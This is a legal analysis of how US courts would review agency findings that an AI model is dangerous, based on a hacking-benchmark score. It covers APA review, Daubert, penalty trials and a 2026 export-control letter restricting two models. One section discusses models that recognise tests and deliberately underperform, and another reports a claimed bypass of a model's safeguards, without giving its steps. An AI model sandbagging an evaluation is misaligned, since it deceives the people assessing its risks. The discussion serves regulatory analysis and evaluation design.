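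In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit rejected the EPA's classification of MDI, an industrial chemical, as a high-risk air pollutant because the agency had not explained why its model was suitable for MDI. The EPA had used a standard computer model of how emissions spread. The model suited most substances, but manufacturers objected that it did not describe the behavior of MDI, which is a solid at ordinary temperatures and gives off very little vapor.

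The court allowed an agency to use one general model for many chemicals, even if the fit is imperfect, without justifying it again for each one. But the more rigidly the agency applies the model, the more closely a court will examine the agency's response when a company presents detailed evidence that the model fits poorly. An agency regulating AI could therefore expect tougher review if it treated the score as conclusive than if it let developers submit other evidence about their AI systems.

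The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) is the best precedent for challenging a rule based on limited data. The commission had banned a foam insulation that released formaldehyde into homes, partly because it estimated that the foam could cause up to 51 cancers per million people. The estimate relied heavily on one experiment, in which 103 of about 240 rats exposed to a high dose developed cancer. The court pointed out that 20 more or fewer cases would have changed the result drastically. It also objected that many of the homes the commission had measured belonged to a group whose occupants had complained, so the sample did not represent homes in general. It overturned the ban for lack of substantial evidence.

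The developer of the 52% model would cite this, since solving five fewer tasks would have put its model below the line. But the Fifth Circuit was reviewing a precise estimate the commission had drawn from imprecise data, and an agency that acknowledges the imprecision is in a better position. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld changes to media ownership rules despite sparse data, and noted that the APA imposes no general duty on agencies to commission their own studies.

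An agency's failure to answer an objection can damage its rule as much as bad data can. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), decided the day before Loper Bright, the Supreme Court paused an EPA plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifted across state borders. The plan covered 23 states, and the EPA had set its emission limits based on which measures were cost-effective across the group. Commenters had asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and court orders soon excluded 12 of them. Five justices thought the EPA had probably failed to answer adequately. Justice Barrett, dissenting with three others, wrote that the commenters had barely raised the point and that the EPA's method did not appear to depend on how many states took part. The ruling was preliminary, but it barred the EPA from enforcing the plan against the states and companies that had sued.

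A hacking benchmark could present almost the same problem. Suppose the agency bases its 50% threshold on trials with all 200 tasks, and a commenter asks what happens if some of the answers leak. The agency doesn't reply, and later removes 40 leaked tasks. If the remaining 160 are harder on average, solving half of them no longer represents the same ability. The developer could then argue that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, and a judge could agree without knowing anything about hacking.

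### Publishing the test and changing it

Since a 1973 case about cement plants, the D.C. Circuit has required agencies to disclose the important data and methods behind a proposed rule in time for comment, so that a company can see a test and object to it. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the court faulted the FCC for publishing staff studies with parts blacked out. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote separately that the text of the APA does not support this duty. The Supreme Court has not adopted his view, but he can now press it there as a justice.

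Courts don't require agencies to publish every detail of their analysis. In the airport case, the FAA had published several pages of analysis giving the number of flights, seats per flight and share of seats filled, and the court found this sufficient. In the chemicals case, industry complained that the EPA had released its final cost-benefit analysis only with the finished rule. The court found that the EPA had given enough notice by inviting comments on an earlier economic assessment.

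Hacking tasks create a harder problem, because published tasks can end up in models' training data. An agency might publish its method, some sample tasks and the scores for each kind of task, and keep the remaining tasks secret. But a developer that can't see those tasks can't show that one was broken or marked wrongly, and the 2008 decision on blacked-out studies would support its complaint. Letting the developer's experts inspect the tasks under a confidentiality order would reduce the problem, but it would not help members of the public who wanted to comment.

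Agencies will also have to change their tests as models improve. The main recent case on such changes is *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued guidance on what evidence companies should submit when applying to sell flavored liquids for e-cigarettes, then rejected applications for lack of strong evidence that the flavors helped adult smokers. The Fifth Circuit concluded that the agency had unfairly switched its requirements, but the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. An agency may change its position if it shows that it is aware of the change, gives good reasons and takes account of serious reliance on the old position. The Court found that the FDA had made no real change on the scientific evidence, because it had never promised in its guidance that a particular kind of study would be enough.

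The FDA had also told applicants that their plans for keeping the products away from minors would be critical, but then did not look at the plans. The Court sent that issue back so the Fifth Circuit could reconsider whether the mistake had made any difference.

An AI agency that had only described its likely tests in guidance could therefore replace them fairly easily. If it had told developers that a particular safeguard report would be critical, it should read that report. But if the 200 tasks and the 50% line are in a binding rule, the agency must apply that rule until it amends it, even if it has a good reason to prefer a different test.

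### What 52% establishes

The 52% score is stronger evidence when the test has more tasks. If the tasks are independent and resemble a random sample of all the hacking tasks that matter, the 95% interval around a score p on n tasks is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The last column of the table gives the chance that the model's underlying ability is above 50%, assuming nothing was known about that ability before the test.

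| Tasks | Solved | 95% interval | Chance that ability exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 42% to 62% | 66% |
| 200 | 104 | 45% to 59% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 520 | 49% to 55% | 90% |
| 2,500 | 1,300 | 50.04% to 53.96% | 98% |

Only the largest test's interval is entirely above the line, and only barely. Real tests are usually less precise than this because their tasks overlap. If the 200 tasks were 40 groups of five similar ones, and success within a group were fairly strongly correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), they would provide about as much information as 67 independent tasks, and the interval would run from about 40% to 64%.

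A court does not have to require that the whole 95% confidence interval lie above 50%. Scientists use the 95% level by convention, and nothing in the APA requires it. Even in formal hearings, an agency normally has to find only that a fact is more likely than not, and every row of the table meets that standard. A judge who required 95% confidence would also in effect replace the agency's threshold with a higher one, because on a 200-task test a model would have to solve 114 tasks, or 57%, before the interval cleared 50%.

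But the judge will expect the agency to have noticed the problem. The agency can argue that its rule refers only to the named tasks, but it must still explain why success on those tasks shows that a model is dangerous. If it claims instead that the score measures a broader ability, it must accept the uncertainty and give a reason for acting anyway. It could follow the court's reasoning in Ethyl and argue that missing a model able to attack hospitals is much worse than imposing some duties on a harmless one. That argument is more persuasive if the duties are light, such as further testing, than if the finding keeps the model off the market.

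### Effort, leaked answers and models that suspect a test

Sampling error is probably not the developer's best argument, because a score can also be wrong in ways that extra tasks don't fix.

A model's score depends on elicitation, meaning how hard testers try to get good work out of it, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or more time. Boyi Wei and colleagues, in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), improved an AI agent's results on hacking puzzles by more than 40% with only eight hours of computing on one advanced chip. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found that letting models produce ten times as much text while they worked improved their progress through simulated attacks by up to 59%. A much smaller gain would lift a model's score from 45% to 52%.

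The 52% figure depends on the testers' budget as well as the model. The developer could argue that no ordinary criminal would spend so much, and the agency could reply that a hostile government would spend more. Either assumption might be reasonable, but the agency has to choose one and explain its choice. If its rule doesn't specify a budget, developers of equally capable models could receive different findings, which would be hard to defend as rational.

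Leaked answers raise test scores. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues asked models to name the faulty file in a software project from only a description of the fault. The best result was 76% on projects in a well-known benchmark but 53% on projects outside it, which suggests that the models partly remembered the benchmark. If 20 of the 200 hacking tasks had leaked and the model solved all of them, excluding them would lower its score from 104 out of 200 (52%) to 84 out of 180 (47%), which is below the threshold.

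Usually only the developer knows what was in the training data, so it has to put that evidence into the administrative record itself. The agency then has to respond, most easily by reporting the score with and without the suspect tasks.

The opposite risk is that a score is too low, because a model that recognizes a test might hold back. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Recognizing a test does not show that a model held back.

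Suppose a rule applies only to models that solve at least half the tasks, and the agency thinks a model that scored 48% was hiding its ability. The agency can't add the missing points. If the rule allowed other evidence, the agency could rely on records in which the model discussed failing on purpose, or on a much higher score after further training. The deference in Baltimore Gas would help the agency defend its interpretation of that evidence. A general finding that models sometimes recognize tests would probably not be enough to support a decision about this model.

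## Do the courtroom rules on expert evidence apply to capability tests?

A judge in a federal trial can stop an expert from testifying if the expert's methods are unreliable. The rules that give judges this power do not apply when a court reviews an agency's record, so a developer that thinks the hacking test is bad science cannot use them there to have the 52% score thrown out. They do apply if the government sues the developer for a penalty in federal court, where a judge could exclude the score if the test is found unreliable.

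### Daubert and Rule 702

The modern approach comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and check that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested they consider whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards control the method's use, and whether the field generally accepts it. In 1999 the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to all expert testimony, which would include an AI evaluator's.

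Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 1, 2023, the rule has stated that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets every requirement, as Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* explains. The standard was not new, but according to committee material on Open Casebook, the drafters wrote it into the rule because some courts had failed to apply it to reliability.

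Concern about forensic science also contributed to the 2023 amendment. According to Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Eric Lander, then co-chairing a review for the president's science advisers, had asked the rules committee for standards to keep forensic testimony valid and not overstated. In a note quoted by JD Supra, the committee warns forensic experts against claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" if their method is subjective. An AI evaluator who presented a 52% score as proof of danger would invite similar criticism.

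### The looser rules for agencies

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern proceedings in federal courts. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally hears no witnesses, so it has no testimony to exclude.

In *Edison Electric Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), industry groups challenged EPA tests that measure how toxic wastewater is by exposing small fish, water fleas and algae to it. The groups argued that the tests had to satisfy Daubert because the government would later use the results as evidence against polluters. Judge Randolph, writing for the D.C. Circuit, rejected this argument because evidence rules determine what a trial court may admit, not how an agency designs the process that will produce the evidence. But he added that if some of the agency's own criteria for a good test mirror Daubert's, the agency can't ignore them without explanation. An AI agency that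 published a standard for validating benchmarks would therefore have to follow it or explain why it had not.

The APA has its own evidence rule for formal hearings. The agency may receive "any oral or documentary evidence", although it should exclude irrelevant or repetitious material. Its order must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence", and the parties can cross-examine witnesses as needed for a full disclosure of the facts. The agency can therefore hear evidence without first finding it reliable, though reliability affects how much weight the evidence gets. This rule would not cover most capability findings unless the AI statute required a formal hearing.

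The Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how lenient the system can be about expert evidence. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for disability benefits, and the Social Security Administration had to decide whether he could do other work. Its expert testified that the country had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters. She relied partly on her own surveys, which she refused to hand over because they were in confidential client files. Biestek's lawyer suggested removing the clients' names, but the official running the hearing did not require her to produce even the redacted files.

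Six justices held that an expert's testimony can be substantial evidence even if she refuses to share her data. Whether it is depends on whether she has a good reason for withholding the data, how well she explains her methods and what else is in the record. Justice Kagan noted for the majority that an expert in federal court would have had to produce all the data she had considered. The majority did not decide whether the evidence against Biestek was enough. The three dissenters thought it was not, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that for all anyone could tell, the numbers had "come out of a hat".

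An agency regulating AI has a better reason to keep its hacking tasks secret than the expert in Biestek had to withhold data, because publishing the tasks could ruin the test. The agency would be safest if it still described the tasks, scoring and results in detail. Justice Sotomayor, who dissented, accepted that a full description of data and methods might sometimes make up for missing data. An official who reported only that the model scored 52% on an undisclosed test would be in a much weaker position. A court might also expect more openness from an agency restricting a company's product than it would in an informal benefits hearing.

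Some judges apply what they call the "spirit" of Daubert to agencies. In *Niam v. Ashcroft* (2004), Judge Posner acknowledged that Daubert does not strictly bind agencies, but wrote that junk science has no more place in their proceedings than in court. An immigration judge had refused to let a Bulgarian family's expert on eastern European politics testify by telephone from Prague in their asylum case, although he had been willing to hear her that way from New Hampshire. He then excluded her written statement too. The appeals court found the exclusion arbitrary, and Posner thought it would be odd for an agency to filter experts more strictly than a court does. A developer could therefore cite the case if the agency refused even to consider its expert's report.

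### Expert reports that arrive too late

A 2014 case about a contaminated factory site in North Carolina involved a finding unusually similar to a capability finding. The EPA scores such sites and can put those that reach 28.50 on a national priority list. Solvent in the wells of a nearby housing development had raised the site's score above that threshold. CTS, which challenged the listing, argued that the EPA had not properly traced the solvent to the old factory, and attached a new expert report to its court papers.

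The D.C. Circuit refused to consider the report because CTS had never given it to the EPA. Courts make only narrow exceptions, mainly when an agency's procedure is in serious doubt, the agency kept out evidence against its position, or the record is too thin for a court to review. The judges also dismissed most of CTS's timely complaints about the EPA's testing as "methodological nit-picking" and upheld the listing.

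Expert evidence can still affect the outcome if it is submitted in time. The opinion contrasted the case with one from 1993, in which the EPA inferred that arsenic dust would blow off a heap of tin smelter waste. The company had submitted detailed expert testimony during the rulemaking that its waste was unlikely to produce airborne dust. The EPA responded with generic studies of waste piles and lost the case.

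An AI developer might have only a few weeks to produce such a report. If the agency announced its finding without first showing the developer the results, the developer could argue that the procedure was defective enough for the court to consider evidence outside the record.

### Should courts apply Daubert to agencies?

Some lawyers want courts to adopt a "regulatory Daubert". Miller and Rein (2001), in *Daubert Executive Order*, objected that courts often uphold an agency if the record contains some support for its conclusion and shows some consideration of opposing points. They argued that such deference is incompatible with Daubert's principles.

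Raul and Dwyer (2003) made a fuller case in *Regulatory Daubert*. They argued that if private litigants are entitled to sound science, the public should be too when an agency makes rules for the whole country. They cited reports by the EPA's own advisers and by congressional auditors that criticized the agency's science. They also relied on the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's account of a "science charade", in which agencies present policy choices as scientific results to avoid answering for them. Under their proposal, judges would examine an agency's methods more skeptically but leave policy to the agency. Raul and Dwyer acknowledged that two courts had expressly rejected Daubert in APA cases and that none had directly accepted their idea.

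The law professor David Bernstein, who thinks Daubert has improved the evidence in private lawsuits, doubts it would do the same for agencies. One of his reasons, given in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What to Do About Federal Agency Science*, is that courts are probably no better at science than agencies. Schachtman Law's *Professor Bernstein's Critique of Regulatory Daubert* adds that some statutes call for precaution and let an agency act on evidence that falls short of scientific proof.

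Daubert also keeps weak evidence from jurors who may not recognize it as weak, whereas an agency's staff are supposed to be able to judge the evidence. Applying Daubert to agencies would do little to settle where a capability threshold belongs, because that is partly a policy choice. Wagner's criticism is still relevant to AI, since an agency could easily present a choice about acceptable risk as a finding about benchmarks. But arbitrary-and-capricious review already requires the agency to explain that choice.

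*When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025) confirms that the proposal has not displaced the usual deference on technical questions.

### When the government sues for a penalty

Suppose the AI act imposes a $10 million penalty for releasing a model above the threshold without certain safety tests. If the government sues for the penalty in federal court, Rule 702 applies to both sides' experts. The developer would also have a right to have a jury decide whether it broke the law, under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a Supreme Court case about water pollution penalties.

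Agencies have often avoided such trials by imposing penalties themselves. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not do this for securities fraud, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in cases that resemble traditional common-law suits. Securities fraud is closely related to common-law fraud, and civil penalties are meant to punish, as traditional court remedies often were.

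Jarkesy may not apply to every AI penalty. The Court left room for "public rights", a poorly defined group of disputes that agencies can decide without a jury. In the past, the Court has included in that group some technical duties with no common-law equivalent. A duty to test a model before release looks like one of those, but a charge that the developer lied to the agency about its test results looks much more like fraud. The Court agreed this year to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, a case about farm workers' visas that could clarify the public-rights exception. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* reports that many lower courts have read Jarkesy cautiously, while some in the Fifth Circuit have read it broadly. Its author works for a legal group that filed a brief supporting agency power in a related case.

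That case, *FCC v. AT&T*, gives Congress a way to keep agencies involved. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for failing to protect customers' location data. In June the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure 8–1, because nobody has to pay such a penalty until the Justice Department wins a new trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that Congress could copy this procedure, and notes that companies may now refuse payment more often.

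A developer under a similar AI act could in effect choose which evidence rules would apply. If it paid the $10 million and appealed, judges would review the agency's factual findings deferentially and without a jury. If it refused to pay and waited to be sued, the Justice Department would have the burden of proof, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement*. A developer with strong experts might prefer the trial, although it would be expensive and would mean openly defying its regulator.

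### Arguing about the law at the trial

The developer may also be able to dispute the agency's reading of the statute at trial, even if it never challenged the rule when the agency issued it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a medical practice sued McKesson over faxed advertisements. The FCC had interpreted the law as not covering faxes received through online services. The trial court thought it had to follow that interpretation, partly because the Hobbs Act sends direct challenges to certain agencies' orders to the appeals courts.

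The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, it held that a trial court must interpret the law independently while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) notes that the Court used "enforcement proceedings" to cover later civil and criminal cases, including those involving parties who had no part in the original order. Congress can still pass a statute barring challenges to the agency's view in these later cases.

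A developer sued for the $10 million could therefore argue for a narrower reading of "dangerous", though that would not help much if the act expressly lets the agency define the term. McLaughlin was also about the meaning of a statute, so it does not settle whether a trial court can reconsider the agency's reasons for choosing 50%.

The wording of the duty determines what the government must prove through its experts. If the act covers any model that "has" a dangerous capability, and no valid rule defines the term, the government must prove that the model is dangerous. If a valid rule defines the capability as solving half of the named tasks, the government only has to prove that the model solved that many. If the duty begins when the agency "finds" that a model is dangerous, the government would argue that the trial concerns only whether the agency made the finding and the developer failed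 to comply. The developer would reply that a jury must also decide whether the finding was right, and neither Jarkesy nor AT&T clearly settles that question.

### The hacking test under the Daubert factors

A dispute over 32 bales of Indian cotton is the best guide to how a court might treat a government test at trial. The importer, Libas, declared the fabric hand-loomed, with a certificate from the Indian government. The US Customs Service applied a new test from its Los Angeles laboratory and reclassified the fabric as power-loomed, which nearly doubled the duty and made the fabric subject to a quota. The test was based on the assumption that hand weavers produce less even cloth than machines do. Libas's expert testified that skilled weavers could match a machine.

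In *Libas, Ltd. v. United States* (1999), the trial judge accepted a test as widely used, but the appeals court set that ruling aside. Writing for the appeals court, Judge Cudahy reasoned that the Daubert factors can help a judge decide how much weight a test deserves, even when nobody disputes that it is admissible. Posner later cited the decision to support applying the spirit of Daubert to agencies. But the trial judge in *Libas* was finding the facts himself, so the case is more useful as an analogy for a penalty suit.

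Customs lost on remand in *Libas, Ltd. v. United States* (2000). Judge Goldberg found that the test failed on every factor he considered. Two government witnesses had called it completely foolproof, but nobody had measured its accuracy, and one of them had tried it only on fabrics whose origin she already knew.

*Testability.* Cudahy described the obvious check, to give testers samples of known origin without telling them which is which. An AI agency could similarly have one team test which models can break into realistic company networks, while another team scores the same models on the hacking tasks without knowing those results. If the agency has not tried this, an expert has little basis for testifying that a score above 50% shows danger.

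The agency may not be able to measure a test's error rate precisely, because few advanced models exist. If it checked 12 models and the test classified all of them correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper limit below 5% would take 59 models without a mistake. Both figures assume that the models are independent samples, which is probably not true of models built by the same company in similar ways.

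The parties would also argue about what counts as an error. In the wastewater case, the EPA reported false positives in 1.3% of tests, while industry alleged rates from 12.5% to 56% using essentially the same data. The EPA counted only results that found toxicity in clean samples. Industry counted every result above the typical one for a given sample, though the court considered such results ordinary variation. An AI agency could report how often its test flags models that clearly can't hack, but that rate would be of little use in judging a model near the threshold.

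A precautionary test can be poor proof against a particular developer. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that the agency's test catches 95% of the dangerous models but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. On average it would flag 9.5 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have only about a 35% chance of being dangerous. By contrast, the EPA designed its wastewater tests to have at most 5% false positives but up to 20% false negatives. At those limits, a flagged model would have a 64% chance of being dangerous. The precautionary test might be a sensible way to choose models for further study, but without other evidence it would not show that a flagged model was more likely than not to be dangerous.

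*Standards.* A written protocol should fix the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, since the score depends on all three. The EPA asked laboratories around the country to try its wastewater tests, and more than 90% completed them according to the required procedures. An AI agency could run a similar study with outside evaluators. If the agency's own testers departed from the protocol, the developer could invoke Rule 702's requirement that a method be reliably applied, even if the method itself was sound.

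Researchers publish a lot about how to evaluate models, but peer reviewers can't fully assess a secret set of tasks. The agency could let independent experts inspect the tasks confidentially and publish their conclusions. Publishing the method only in the agency's own bulletin would probably count for little, as it did for Customs.

*Acceptance.* Researchers commonly use hacking tasks to compare models, but that does not mean they accept a particular score as proof of danger. Cudahy made the same point about the cotton test, which could consist of standard elements without being a standard way to identify hand-loomed cloth. The developer could also cite the research on leaked answers.

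A judge would probably let an expert testify that the model solved 104 of 200 tasks, provided the testers had followed their protocol. The judge might well exclude an opinion that the score proves the model dangerous, unless someone had checked the test against realistic attacks. But Daubert gives trial judges a lot of discretion, and another judge might admit the opinion and let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

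### The same test in two courts

The same weaknesses matter less when a court only reviews the agency's record.

| Point in dispute | Review of the agency's record | Penalty trial |
|---|---|---|
| The agency keeps its tasks secret | Acceptable in some cases, with a good reason and a clear account of the method | The government's expert must hand over the data considered, perhaps under a confidentiality order |
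| The developer has a new study | The court normally refuses to look at it | The developer can present it through a qualified expert |
| Nobody has compared scores with realistic attacks | The finding may survive if the agency reasonably explains why it relied on the score | The judge may exclude the opinion that the model is dangerous |
| The test deliberately flags too many models | A precautionary statute may justify it | The result is weaker proof against this developer |

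The wastewater decision illustrates both columns. The court upheld the tests partly because toxicity, unlike the concentration of a chemical, has no true value apart from the test that defines it. A capability that a rule defines as solving half of the named tasks is similar. The EPA still had to show that its tests bore a rational relationship to conditions in real rivers, which it did with several studies. But Randolph stressed that upholding a method does not establish that any particular result is correct, and a polluter could still dispute its own result in an enforcement case. The EPA had warned against seeking a civil penalty based on a single test. An AI agency could likewise retest the 52% model before asking the Justice Department to sue.

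## Can the government act on a capability finding without ordinary review?

The government can avoid most of the APA review a developer would otherwise get by acting under export-control law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models this way, by private letter and without public comment or a hearing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the letter cited, exempts such decisions from the APA. A developer can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but that argument rarely succeeds.

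### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter notifies one company that it needs a license for particular exports. This one required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either of the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

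Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that the officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), public reports said the concern came from another American company, which feared that the bypass would unlock the model's full hacking abilities.

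Anthropic disputed both the finding and the standard behind it. The demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without any bypass. Before the release, testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic also argued that no developer can rule out every narrow bypass, so applying the same standard to others would stop new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in this account, but the letter contained no test result or capability threshold to weigh against it.

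On June 26, a second letter lifted the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter did not mention Fable 5. On June 30, the department withdrew the requirement.

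Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later defended the process before a House committee. He said the letter had not needed interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the action. He said the action was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing models.

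### Export law without the APA

The Export Control Reform Act exempts functions performed under it from the APA's rules on rulemaking and hearings, and from its chapter on judicial review. The department therefore did not have to propose anything or take comments, and a court could not review the letter under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The exemption also covers section 706, on which the Supreme Court based Loper Bright, so a judge who thinks the department has misread the export law can't rely on that section to impose a better reading.

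This matters because the letter's legal basis was open to challenge. The letter cited a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown identified several ways in which this went beyond past practice:

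- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Anthropic's customers use its models in this way.
- A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think it lacks that power now.
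- The regulation concerns particular countries and users, but the license requirement covered every foreign person in the world.

Under ordinary review, the department would have had trouble defending its definition of "export". It had taken the opposite position in its own advisory opinions for more than a decade, so a court would have had little reason to give the new reading Skidmore respect. Kessler's bureau could reply that access to a powerful model can give a foreign government much of what it would gain from owning it. Reddie similarly observes that the capability crosses the border while the model stays on American servers. That is a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but it does not show that the 2018 Act already covers remote access.

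### Claims that officials acted outside their powers

Courts sometimes hear a claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, even when no statute provides for review. The leading example is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had prohibited the labor board from putting professional employees into a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board combined them without a vote, and the Supreme Court let the professionals sue.

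In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Court confined such claims to violations about as plain as that one. Texas and a private landowner wanted to overturn a federal license to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Six justices held that they could not use the normal route to court because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding, and that they could not avoid this limit by calling the license *ultra vires*. Justice Kavanaugh compared an *ultra vires* claim to a Hail Mary pass, a losing football team's long throw in the last seconds. A challenger must show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute, not just that it misread the statute. The claim is also unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has closed off all other forms of review.

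The government could argue that the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from the APA also bars all other judicial review of export controls. A developer would answer that the exemption bars only review under the APA. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit considered an *ultra vires* claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile group, which argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Act by placing it on an export blacklist. The group lost because it could not show a clear violation.

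The developer of a restricted model would face the same difficulty. Treating remote access as an export may be a poor reading of the Act, but no provision specifically forbids it. The developer could better challenge how the department chose the technology. The Act requires federal agencies to identify emerging technologies together, in a process that includes public notice and comment, and lets the department put interim controls on the technologies they identify. If the agencies never identified a category that included these models, the department skipped a step that Congress required. Kessler's answer about interagency review doesn't settle this, because he was comparing the letter with a license application. A judge might still see the missing step as an unmet condition rather than a violated prohibition, and reject the claim.

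Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, brought the lawsuit that came closest to testing these questions. The legal-technology company sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the court to vacate the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). A week later the government withdrew the requirement, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

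Courts normally dismiss a suit once there is nothing left to decide, but they can continue if the government seems likely to repeat what it did. Kessler gave Legion some evidence of that likelihood when he told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer could get a ruling more reliably by ignoring the letter and raising its legal arguments when prosecuted, but few executives would try this because a willful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

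### The constitutional right to notice

The exemption does not bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring such claims even though he could not get APA review of his firing. An AI developer's most useful claim is probably due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee that the government will not take liberty or property without fair procedure.

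The best recent precedent is *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), which the D.C. Circuit decided on August 18. The Pentagon had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", disqualifying it from certain federal contracts, grants and loans. Judge Garcia held that the damage to Hesai's reputation, combined with the loss of its right to be considered for those contracts, entitled it to fair procedure. Before finalizing the listing, the Pentagon had to notify Hesai, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing.

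The Pentagon answered that the list protected national security. The court accepted that officials could withhold classified material, but required a specific reason for postponing the notice itself. The Pentagon suggested that companies might use a warning to hide their ties to foreign governments, but Hesai had been on the list before and already knew that officials were interested in it. The court did not require Hesai to show what evidence it would have submitted. Hesai won a new procedure but not immediate removal from the list.

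Four days earlier, the same court had rejected a due process claim from the drone maker DJI. DJI had argued only that the label effectively shut it out of its trade, a harder standard to meet. The D.C. Circuit still reviewed at least part of the listing. It found substantial evidence for part of the Pentagon's case and sent another part back to the trial court (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

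None of these cases involved an export letter or a capability finding, and the government could distinguish them. It could cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about substandard tea, in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. An "is informed" letter is also private, so it may damage a company's reputation less than a published list. Anthropic would have replied that the letter in practice cut off American customers too, and that news of it spread worldwide within hours. It could also have cited *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In that case the D.C. Circuit required notice and a chance to reply before the president could make a Chinese-owned company give up four wind-farm businesses, even though Congress had barred judicial review of the president's decision itself.

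### Two rulings on Anthropic as a security risk

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the export letter arrived. It had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two procurement statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, which reached opposite results. The dispute concerned contract terms and trust rather than the model's capabilities, but the rulings are the best evidence of how judges review a security finding about an AI company.

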